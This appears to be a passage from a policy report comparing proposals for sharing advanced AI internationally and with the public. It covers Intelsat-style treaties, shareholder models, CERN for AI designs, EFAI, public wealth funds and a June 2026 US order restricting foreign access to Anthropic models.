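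Shareholders do have a reason to resist such a ban, since it would cost them sales. American investors, who have votes and lobbyists in Washington, would lose money along with the foreign ones. Their influence could protect sales to large, profitable markets, but it would do less for a poor country, where the lost sales would hardly affect the share price.

### Which promise is harder to cancel

| | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
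|---|---|---|
| What is promised | Profits and paid use of models that the project releases; votes and chips for members | Profits, and votes with most shares; no right to use the models |
| To whom | Members and all countries in good standing | Anyone able to buy shares |
| Who can withdraw it | Congress; the project's voters, and possibly the United States alone | The host government, by seizure, sanctions or tax; the board, by withholding dividends |
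| What withdrawal would cost the host | Allied money, chips, and computers on allied soil | Compensation, and losses for American investors |

Bostrom argues that property is safer than a treaty. When Congress overrides a commitment to another country, as it did with Britain in 1946, that country has no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it. Congress could not remove that duty entirely with an ordinary law.

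On income, this seems right. A government that seized the world's most valuable company would owe its owners a vast sum and would frighten other holders of American shares. A shareholder who saw trouble coming could also sell, but MacAskill's draft doesn't explain how a country could cash in its equity. Members that left the original Intelsat had to pay what they owed, plus an agreed amount towards contracts already signed.

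The protection has limits, some of which Bostrom points out. Emergency laws have let presidents freeze foreign-owned assets. Compensation can take a very long time. The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court awarded them about $100 million in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A foreign government that needed a withheld model could likewise win its case and be offered money instead of the model.

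It probably wouldn't have a case. The constitutional protection covers seizure, and American courts don't generally treat a limit on whom a company may sell to as a seizure of its shareholders' property. An ordinary tax increase wouldn't count either. So the promises not to impose special taxes on AGI companies, or not to cut off customers in a given country, would depend on laws, treaties and pledges that a later government could change. Bostrom finds the same weakness in the Intelsat design.

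Only MacAskill's plan offers outsiders any use of the models that could later be withdrawn, and it offers rather little. The treaty would allow the project to withhold a model. If the United States broke the treaty openly, its partners would have the computers on their own territory and, if the safeguards survived negotiation, the kill switches. They could use the switches to stop the American data centres, but this would take the model away from everyone. The threat might still deter the United States while the project was training its next model. It would be a weaker threat if the United States had copied the weights to computers outside the project.

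Bostrom thinks the two approaches are compatible. A company could start under ordinary corporate law, and governments could add a treaty later if they became willing. He also suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that, for example, any two-thirds of the keyholders could halt the American data centres. With those additions, his model would give partners most of the defences they have in MacAskill's plan, and investors would keep the constitutional protection for their money. It still wouldn't include a promise that foreigners could use what they partly owned, which governments would have to negotiate separately.

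## CERN for AI designs

Intelsat gave its members the technical data behind its satellites, while CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, publishes its results for everyone, including countries that don't fund it. Politicians and researchers have been calling for a "CERN for AI" for years, but people use the name for very different plans. Most of these plans would restrict access to the most capable models, although the name suggests that governments would share AI on terms similar to CERN's.

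### What CERN shares

Under its founding convention of 1953, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory, and more than ten others have joined since. Other countries can join if the existing members agree unanimously. Each member has one vote in the governing council, although richer members pay more. Scientists don't need to come from a member country to work there. The United States is only an observer, yet Americans are one of the largest groups using the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest particle accelerator.

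CERN has also given away valuable by-products. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989 to help physicists exchange information, and in 1993 CERN put the software in the public domain. Anyone could build on it without paying or asking permission, and CERN could not reverse the release.

Access to a laboratory's machines is easier to withdraw than access to its published research. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's members decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse. In November 2024 several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to its facilities, though they could still read everything CERN published.

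CERN's members lose little by publishing their results openly. A measurement of the Higgs boson has no obvious military use, and no company loses customers when CERN publishes one. In AI research, by contrast, a better training method could help a competitor or a hostile government within months. Model weights are also the finished product as well as a research result, so a laboratory that applied CERN's publication rule strictly would give away the models it built.

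### The Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four international bodies that governments might set up. Several of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper compares only one of the four, an AI Safety Project, with CERN. The project would give leading researchers computers and access to advanced models so that they could work on making AI safer. It would share its research but wouldn't give outsiders a model to use.

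The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership between governments and companies. It would develop or distribute cutting-edge AI, especially for societies that lack the money and infrastructure to get it themselves and whose needs commercial developers may ignore. Ho and colleagues compared it with Gavi, which helps poor countries obtain vaccines, and with the nuclear fuel bank that the IAEA runs in Kazakhstan. The fuel bank holds enriched uranium that a country can buy if its normal supply breaks down, which gives the country fuel for its power station but not an enrichment plant.

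An AI version of the fuel bank could hold the weights and let countries use the model. Recipients would still depend on a supplier, but not on a single government that might fall out with them. A country that lost access to an American model, as India lost its American reactor fuel, could use the Collaborative's model instead, if that model was good enough.

Ho and colleagues worried that the Collaborative would spread dangerous capabilities by widening access to AI. They noted that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals as well as help discover drugs, so the Collaborative might be unable to fulfill its purpose of distributing its best systems widely.

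The problem would probably grow as training costs fall. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Many more groups could eventually build systems able to cause serious harm. In that case, they thought, governments might consider controlling the inputs to AI, such as chips, and allowing only safe forms of access. The same estimates suggest that withholding a model from a country mainly delays it. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years, and a country refused access could then build its own unless someone also controlled its chips.

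Ho and colleagues also doubted how much access alone would achieve. Many communities lack reliable internet, computing power or people with the right training, so the Collaborative might have to pay for education and infrastructure as well. They suggested, more speculatively, that offering access could persuade governments to join an agreement on AI safety. The Collaborative would then need to be able to cut off members that broke the agreement, which would make it a less reliable supplier.

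### MAGIC, a single closed laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would make cloud companies block any training run above a set amount of computing, initially 10^24 operations. MacAskill's later plan set a limit a thousand times higher, but training runs were much larger by then. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow AI systems, built for particular tasks, would remain legal everywhere.

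The paper cites CERN as a precedent for controlling access to a technology by concentrating expensive equipment in one place, not for its openness. CERN does control access to its collider this way, but it has never tried to stop other countries from building accelerators, and it doesn't keep what it learns secret.

MAGIC would be secretive by design. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its staff would work in separate compartments, under background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would stop them from working on similar projects afterwards. Those clauses would remove one of the most lasting ways CERN shares its benefits, since its visiting physicists and engineers take its techniques home with them. The laboratory would be in a neutral and secure place,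 with Singapore suggested as the site.

Members would receive benefits in two stages. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for science, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and might produce a cure for cancer. The laboratory would release each discovery to all members after checking that it posed no safety risk. Sharing information with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have all of it, and nobody could take back the instructions for making a drug once they were released.

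General-purpose systems would come later, and only if MAGIC judged them safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues expected these systems to automate a large part of the economy, so members would have to divide the profits fairly. How members would use the systems themselves is less clear, because a laboratory with no internet connection can't offer hosted access. If member states deployed the models, as Hausenloy and colleagues imagined, someone would have to move copies out of a highly secure building and guard each one elsewhere.

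The biggest tension in the MAGIC proposal is between open membership and screening. The proposal calls for early, credible promises that any country can join, because a worldwide ban needs wide support and because countries left out of an AI race may suffer most from it. But it acknowledges that inclusion could trade off directly against security, so it recommends broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research. MAGIC would look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models, which are easier to understand, but applying those methods to the largest models could make them far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those from member countries.

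Most members would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI in exchange for discoveries from a laboratory they couldn't inspect. If the laboratory withheld a discovery on safety grounds, they would have little way to check whether the grounds were good. They could threaten to leave and start their own project, but export controls on chips would make that threat unconvincing from nearly all of them. The United States and China, suggested as possible champions of the treaty, would find it much easier to leave. The deal would also become more demanding over time, because the computing limit would be lowered as training methods improved.

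Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this. Their argument depends on how dangerous uncontrolled AGI is. If it could kill everyone, preventing it is worth more to a small country than any share of the profits, and accepting the secrecy is reasonable. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller would see the project as a monopoly run by other people.

### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

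The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published the most detailed European plan. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. It estimates that the institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, the member countries and companies would provide most of the initial funding. Later, the institution could also earn income by licensing its models and renting out spare computing capacity.

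The proposal rejects CERN's own legal form, a treaty between governments, because negotiating one takes years. It favors a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research partnerships with governments and industry. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking that buys and runs European supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A Joint Undertaking can pay high salaries and admit countries outside the EU. It can pass profits on to its members only if its governing board agrees.

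This speed has a drawback for members outside the EU. EU governments create a Joint Undertaking by adopting a regulation, which they can later amend. Britain or Canada could vote on the institution's board but not on the regulation that governs it. In a treaty organisation like CERN, changing the founding document requires the members' consent.

### Members and security levels

Petropoulos and colleagues would admit the EU countries, the other three countries in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to cloud-based products and basic research with no security implications. Both groups would pay, but full members would pay much more. Universities and businesses from other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. A company from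 a full member could be turned away if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government. The board could suspend a member's votes or expel it, for example for passing on technology without permission.

Votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, an arrangement closer to Intelsat's than to CERN's. Because countries would have to pay, a poor country would probably get only what the institution released to the whole world.

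Security would vary by programme. Most work would be in the lower security tier, where networks of universities and companies across Europe would collaborate fairly openly. An in-house team at a central site would do the upper-tier work, such as AI for cybersecurity, which could also help attackers. Secrecy would be the exception, and a team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme.

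### Three stages of release

The same approach applies to finished models. The project would open-source them at first and tighten access as they became more dangerous. The idea comes from a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Risk from the model | What outsiders would get | What the institution could take back |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The weights, free to anyone | Nothing |
| Too high for open release | Weights for qualified firms that help fund the research; products from those firms for everyone else | Licences and future versions, though a firm might keep a copy |
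| Extreme | Use of a model that the institution hosts | All access, at once |

A board of independent experts would recommend when to scale up or release a model, and representatives of the member governments would make the major decisions. The institution would set capability thresholds in advance, so that a model with a certain level of skill in synthetic biology, for instance, would trigger closer monitoring. This is an advantage over plans that let officials decide at the time, because a start-up could predict roughly when the institution would stop releasing free models. The start-up would keep the models it already had and would fall behind only as better ones appeared.

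But AGI would almost certainly belong in the last category, so the institution would give away its weaker models and offer only hosted access to its most valuable one. Petropoulos and colleagues expected hosted models to earn more than the research programmes needed, which would let member countries share the surplus. The main benefit would therefore shift from knowledge that anyone in the world could use to income for governments that had paid to join.

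### What Europe launched in December 2026

"CERN for AI" was already a political slogan when the blueprint appeared. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for such an institution in 2024. In February 2025, the Commission came to a summit in Paris with a plan for AI research facilities that officials likened to CERN, according to The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap* (2025).

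On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, describes it as a non-profit research laboratory that will pool public computers and private money. It will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's German owner, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running day and night.

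The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It will probably be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, since the Commission has promised to speed up approval of one. EU countries use these consortia to run joint digital projects, and others in the EU can join later, on fair and reasonable terms.

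EFAI appears to have grown out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "Frontier AI Initiative". In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the organisers wanted to work on AI agents, robots and models that predict how the physical world behaves, but hadn't settled the funding, location or leadership. The planning therefore began before the US order of June 2026 on foreign access, though the order made it easier to argue for a European alternative.

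### How open EFAI can be

EFAI's founders call it an "open" laboratory and say that they expect breakthroughs "based on open science". Open science usually means publishing papers, and often data and code, but not necessarily the weights of a laboratory's best models. If EFAI publishes only papers, outsiders will learn how a model works, but only those with enough computers will be able to build one. Releasing data, code and weights as well would give outsiders things that nobody could later withdraw.

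The founders have other aims that don't fit easily with publishing everything. They want to keep AI researchers in Europe, as CERN's founders wanted to stop physicists from leaving for America after the Second World War. They also want EFAI to produce new European start-ups. A start-up needs something its competitors lack, such as a patent or a few months' head start, so some results will probably reach European companies before anyone else. They also say EFAI would strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, but American and Chinese companies, which have far more computers, would often be the quickest to exploit whatever it published.

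The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on the earlier plan, similarly says the laboratory should concentrate on research best done in-house, especially work with security implications or both civilian and military uses. If EFAI follows that advice, the closed part of its work will grow as its models improve, much as in the think tank's own blueprint.

EFAI's partners could also withdraw some of their support. The governments are only "planning" to provide computing time, a weaker promise than the private partners' commitment of money, and a country that ran short of computers could reduce its contribution. AMD's chips remain subject to American export controls, so a laboratory meant to reduce dependence on the United States may still need American permission for new hardware.

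### RAISE and its pledges

The Commission has a separate scheme for academic scientists, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which aims to widen researchers' access to AI. In October 2026, the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute. They can offer advanced models, computing time, software licences, data or training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The first pledges came from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind.

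RAISE serves scientists across many institutions, as CERN does, but its donors keep ownership of what they lend. Physicists can rely on the Large Hadron Collider because governments paid for it together and can't easily withdraw their shares, whereas a biologist using a donated model could lose it if the company's priorities change. The Commission asks donors to show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, which should discourage short-lived donations made for publicity. But Nvidia and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, are American companies, and the US government could restrict what they provide even if their pledges were sincere.

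### Do the European schemes fall short of a CERN?

Critics argue that Europe's efforts lack what makes CERN work, a shared facility that no member could afford alone and that outperforms anything elsewhere. Petropoulos and colleagues made this case against the AI Factories, an EU programme that gives start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers. The EU limited its computing investment to €400 million per factory, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, while OpenAI and other companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. Petropoulos and colleagues also thought the programme had no focused research strategy and its managers weren't prepared for increasingly autonomous AI.

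EFAI looks small by the same standard. Its starting budget of just over €1 billion is about 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would need in three years. The public computing time adds a good deal to that, but the private commitment is €160 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027, the year EFAI expects to open.

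Defenders can answer that no single scheme has to be a CERN. The Centre for Future Generations describes a division of labour in which very large planned data centres called AI Gigafactories would supply the computing, another EU strategy would provide data, and RAISE would coordinate and support academic research. The new laboratory would do the sensitive in-house work that the others can't. The think tank assumed that governments would carry out all the parts promptly and properly. It expected the laboratory to launch in the first quarter of 2026, and it launched in December.

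Another defence is that EFAI doesn't need to match American companies at what they already do. Its founders want it to do research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and too expensive for universities, and they say its work goes beyond large language models. A non-profit laboratory can try unfashionable ideas because it has no product to release. Petropoulos and colleagues likewise cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with relatively modest resources, as a reason not to assume that the richest developer always wins.

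This is a good defence of EFAI as science. If the laboratory discovered a cheaper or more reliable way to build AI and published it, every country could use the method, and no government could withdraw it. The argument is less convincing as an answer to dependence on American models. If a hospital lost access to one of those models, a promising paper would be little help until a company had turned it into a product.

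EFAI's modest size may also make it easier to keep open. A laboratory unlikely to build the most dangerous model in the world can publish most of its work, as CERN can, with little worry about who reads it. If its members raised its budget to the €30 billion that critics want, they would have a much stronger case for keeping its best work to themselves.

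## What the proposals promise the host country's own public

A laboratory that publishes everything gives its own country's residents the same as everyone else, but a project that keeps its best work secret has to decide separately what to give the taxpayers who fund it. Plans for allied and international projects mostly deal with what governments would owe one another, and the US-China Commission didn't mention the public. The promises to ordinary Americans, which are mostly of money, come from a different debate that took off in 2026, about whether the public should own part of the AI companies.

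### Use, products and money

Residents of the host country could be given access to the model, products made with it, or money from it. People with access choose which problems to use the model on. A small company can have it write software, and a university can use it to test its own hypotheses. Many people already have such access. ChatGPT alone has a billion users worldwide, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A government that took over the leading developers and kept their best models for official work would therefore be taking access away from its residents.

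A project that shares products keeps the model and distributes what the model helped to make, such as a medicine. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it may do this as its systems become riskier, releasing technologies that the AI developed "rather than the AI itself". A patient gains as much from a cure as from access to the model that found it, and probably more. But the project would choose which diseases to study, and academic chemists would lack the means to make such discoveries themselves. The price would depend on who held the patent, and a government could address this in advance by committing to license its discoveries cheaply.

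Money is the most flexible benefit for a household, but it is less useful to a firm or a university, which can't buy access to a model that nobody sells.

In a policy paper published in April 2026, which Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI accepts that developers may have to restrict some systems. It argues that people can still take part in the AI economy without the most powerful models, as long as they have AI that is useful, affordable and private. That seems fine for someone who wants help with a tax return, but how useful a start-up's model is depends on what its competitors have. In June 2026, selected American firms could use a frontier model that the general public couldn't.

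OpenAI has also given grants to a European trade-policy centre and a Brazilian mathematics institute for projects that cover a possible "Right to AI", and it expects results in 2027. It's not yet clear whether such a right would cover frontier models or only decent ones.

### From the Windfall Clause to public shareholding

An early proposal for sharing the money was the 2020 Windfall Clause, by a group including O'Keefe, who later wrote *Chips for Peace*. Companies would pledge to share very large profits before anyone knew which of them, if any, would reach the threshold. Signing has a low expected cost while such profits look unlikely, and it earns the company some goodwill.

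Once a company passed the threshold, it would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and would have strong reasons to renegotiate, or to keep reported profits low by reinvesting them. The clause also aimed to benefit humanity in general, so residents of the host state would have no special claim. It binds companies, and if a government owned the AGI project outright, a later legislature could drop a similar pledge.

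The 2026 proposals would mostly transfer shares now instead of profits later. This avoids the accounting problem, since a shareholder benefits from a rising share price even if the company reports no profit. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in the firms adopting AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and leaves policymakers and companies to work out where the fund's assets would come from. Gardels notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. A fund that received these shares and sold none would own between a fifth and a quarter of each company after ten years.

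In July the Financial Times reported a smaller idea, that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. The aim was for other leading AI companies to hand over similar stakes, and the shares might go into "Trump accounts", the investment accounts the government has begun to open for children at birth. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration.

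A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would make each large AI company pay a one-time tax of half its stock into a public fund. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business, so that the public owned half of that part only. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

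Giving the public a stake in AI companies has support outside the left. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in these companies and make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance said Trump prefers equity to cash payouts. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of July. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said that AI companies should transfer half their stock to a public fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

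Anthropic (2026) prefers individual accounts. Its economic framework would extend the existing accounts for children to all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Equity in AI companies could be one source of funding, and holders could withdraw money for retraining or relocation. Anthropic admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses in the near future.

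Sanders's office overstates things a little when it cites Anthropic as having proposed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. The Anthropic page it links to collects ideas that the company says don't necessarily represent its own position. Anthropic's later framework does list such funds, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, but only among the responses to unprecedented unemployment.

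### What five per cent comes to

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gave 5% of its shares, worth $50 billion, to a public fund. The United States has roughly 340 million residents, so each person's stake would be worth about $147. If the fund earned 5% a year and paid all of it out, each resident would get $7.35 a year, or about $29 for a family of four.

More companies would take part if the proposal succeeded. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that half the stock of the companies covered by his bill is worth $7 trillion, which values the companies at about $14 trillion in total. That total is high for the 5% plan, since the bill covers many more firms than the leading AI developers.

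| Public stake | Value of the fund | Stake per resident | Yearly payout at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $7 |
| 5% of companies worth $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 50% of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

Alaska, which has paid residents an oil-fund dividend since 1982, set the 2026 payment at $1,200, according to Schena. For a 5% stake in AI companies to pay every American that much, the companies would have to be worth about $163 trillion. So the reported OpenAI plan would pay little unless AI companies became many times more valuable than they are now, which could happen if one of them built AGI.

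The $1,030 in the last row agrees with the office's estimate of more than $1,000 each, but paying that amount would use up the whole payout. Nothing would be left for health care, education and housing, which the bill's supporters also want the fund to help pay for.

A 5% payout also assumes that the shares earn that much. Lichtenberg cites OpenAI's projection of a $14 billion loss in 2026, while Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter. Companies that lose money seldom pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to send out payments. If share prices then rose by less than 5% a year, the fund would shrink. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but losses would still reduce residents' payments.

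### Why money is easier to promise

A cash payment, such as a cheque for $103, doesn't help anyone design a pathogen or train a rival model. Access to the model carries both risks, even if it is limited to people inside the host country. The United States has 340 million people, including criminals, foreign agents and millions of foreign residents, and its export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. If the government promised AGI to everyone, it would have to check identities and supervise hundreds of millions of users. It would also need chips to serve them, and it would want the same chips for the next model.

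Residents can also check a promise of money more easily than a promise of access to the AI. They know whether the payment arrived and how much it was. Most couldn't tell whether the model they received was the government's best or one from two generations earlier, so officials could quietly weaken the promise of access.

Payments could be cut too, though a cut would at least be visible. Alaska's dividend has fallen by more than half since its peak of over $3,200 in 2022. The US government already owns shares on which residents have no claim. It has made about 30 deals with companies since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, and Schena notes that the income goes back to the government without being set aside for a specific use. Its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel had gained nearly 400% by July. Unless Congress wrote a rule for AI shares, the public's return would probably go into the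 federal budget in the same way.

A financial stake might influence access. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have its own interest at stake when it decided whether to limit a model's release. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% holding would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). That would give the government a reason to let the company sell its models, but a weak one if officials feared a biological attack. Revenue does sometimes soften security rules. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. But a government that wanted income would favour the customers who pay most, which wouldn't necessarily make the models affordable for a public library or a small college.

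Shares alone don't give citizens a right to use the models, any more than they would give one to Bostrom's foreign shareholders.

### Who could use a nationalised model

Public ownership of the models would not guarantee that the public could use them. Ackerman, the journalist who called for nationalisation in October, wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) in November because many readers had taken his column for a request to rescue the companies. He would pay the owners nothing and use the Defense Production Act to take control. He treats this as a matter of sovereignty. His description of AI as a weapon of mass destruction is a good argument for taking it away from a few rich men, but it is an equally good argument for keeping it from everyone else, because governments don't let citizens use such weapons, even publicly owned ones.

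*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, is much more specific about use. It would divide the companies into two parts. Public bodies similar to the national laboratories would develop the models, under the supervision of Congress. The computers that run the models would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution, and strict price rules. The most important models could become open and transparent, and advertisers couldn't pay to influence them. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

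Schneier and Sanders make the clearest offer of use to a host country's public in any of the 2026 proposals, but it applies only if the companies fail in the financial markets, and it isn't a plan for AGI. They want the laboratories to make AI useful instead of trying to replace people with AGI, which they call a fanciful goal. They also think the leading models are much alike, with free ones only a few months behind. If that stayed true, the government would have little reason to restrict its own model. A model that could help someone make a weapon would be harder to run as a utility because its operator, unlike an electricity company, would have to ask what people wanted to use it for and sometimes refuse.

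### The case that government control would narrow access

Thierer argues the opposite in his June essay for the R Street Institute. If the government owned AI companies, he says, officials would decide which firms deserved support and which uses were acceptable. Reviews and licences would slow newcomers, and the public would have fewer models to choose from. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board, concluded that it was protecting the airlines from competition, and he helped to abolish it.

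Thierer also fears political control over AI models' output. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he thinks officials could similarly pressure an AI company over its model's answers.

The argument about choice is strong against a single national project. Someone whose request one company refuses can try another today, but couldn't if the government had bought up the supply of advanced chips and closed every other frontier laboratory. The argument is much weaker against a 5% government stake in each of several competing firms, which Thierer counts as "soft" nationalisation. Those firms would still compete for customers, although the government would have an extra way to pressure them.

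Private ownership doesn't guarantee access to the most capable models either. Thierer mentions that Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public immediately because it considered the model too powerful. When the stake talks became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, even though the government owned no shares in the company. Competition helps people get models that companies are willing and allowed to sell.

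Objections to state ownership don't count against paying the public. Thierer prefers broad taxes or general regulation to state ownership, and a tax on AI profits could pay for the same dividend without giving officials any shares. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise argues that Congress should reject federal stakes in AI companies.

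### A say over how the system is used

Most of the financial proposals would leave residents with no influence over what the models do. A 5% holding can't outvote the other shareholders, and an investment account gives its owner only money. A resident could collect the dividend every year while her employer used the same company's model to replace her or the police used it to watch her.

Sanders's bill goes further than the other money plans by creating a seven-member commission to vote the public's shares. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would use those votes to block harmful decisions and promote better ones. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. With half the stock, the commission could have a great deal of power,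 but residents would depend on presidential nominees to use it well. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues more generally that public ownership can still leave elites in control.

Wider access isn't among the commission's stated goals, which are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Public safety could easily become a reason to withhold a model. The summary reserves places for representatives of labour, privacy and public safety, and for experts in AI safety and in managing large funds, but none for universities, small firms or anyone else who mainly wants to use the models.

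## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No real security scare has yet tested most of the promises in these proposals. The closest test came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models and the company switched them off for everyone in response. Most customers regained access within three weeks, but allies learned how quickly they could lose a model they already used.

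### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's models to find and fix software flaws. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

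Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, helped check Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, and Anthropic offered it in early June. The EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

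In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, whether that person was abroad or in the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

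### A licence for using a model

American export law also covers what a foreigner receives inside the United States, which officials call a deemed export, and so did Lutnick's order. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence for every destination and every foreign person, so it needed one for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as for a customer in Toronto.

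The Commerce Department usually controls technology through published rules, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. Lutnick instead sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that such a letter doesn't require the other departments' approval and that there had been no interagency review. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in a decision that cut off every ally.

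The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Those laws much more naturally justify keeping a model from Chinese or Russian spies than from Canadians. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that Congress requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

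Export specialists quoted in the Miami Herald said the export regulations don't control remote access, which is how customers normally use an AI model. The Bureau's November rule on chips avoids this problem by requiring a licence to supply the hardware. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented use of export control law.

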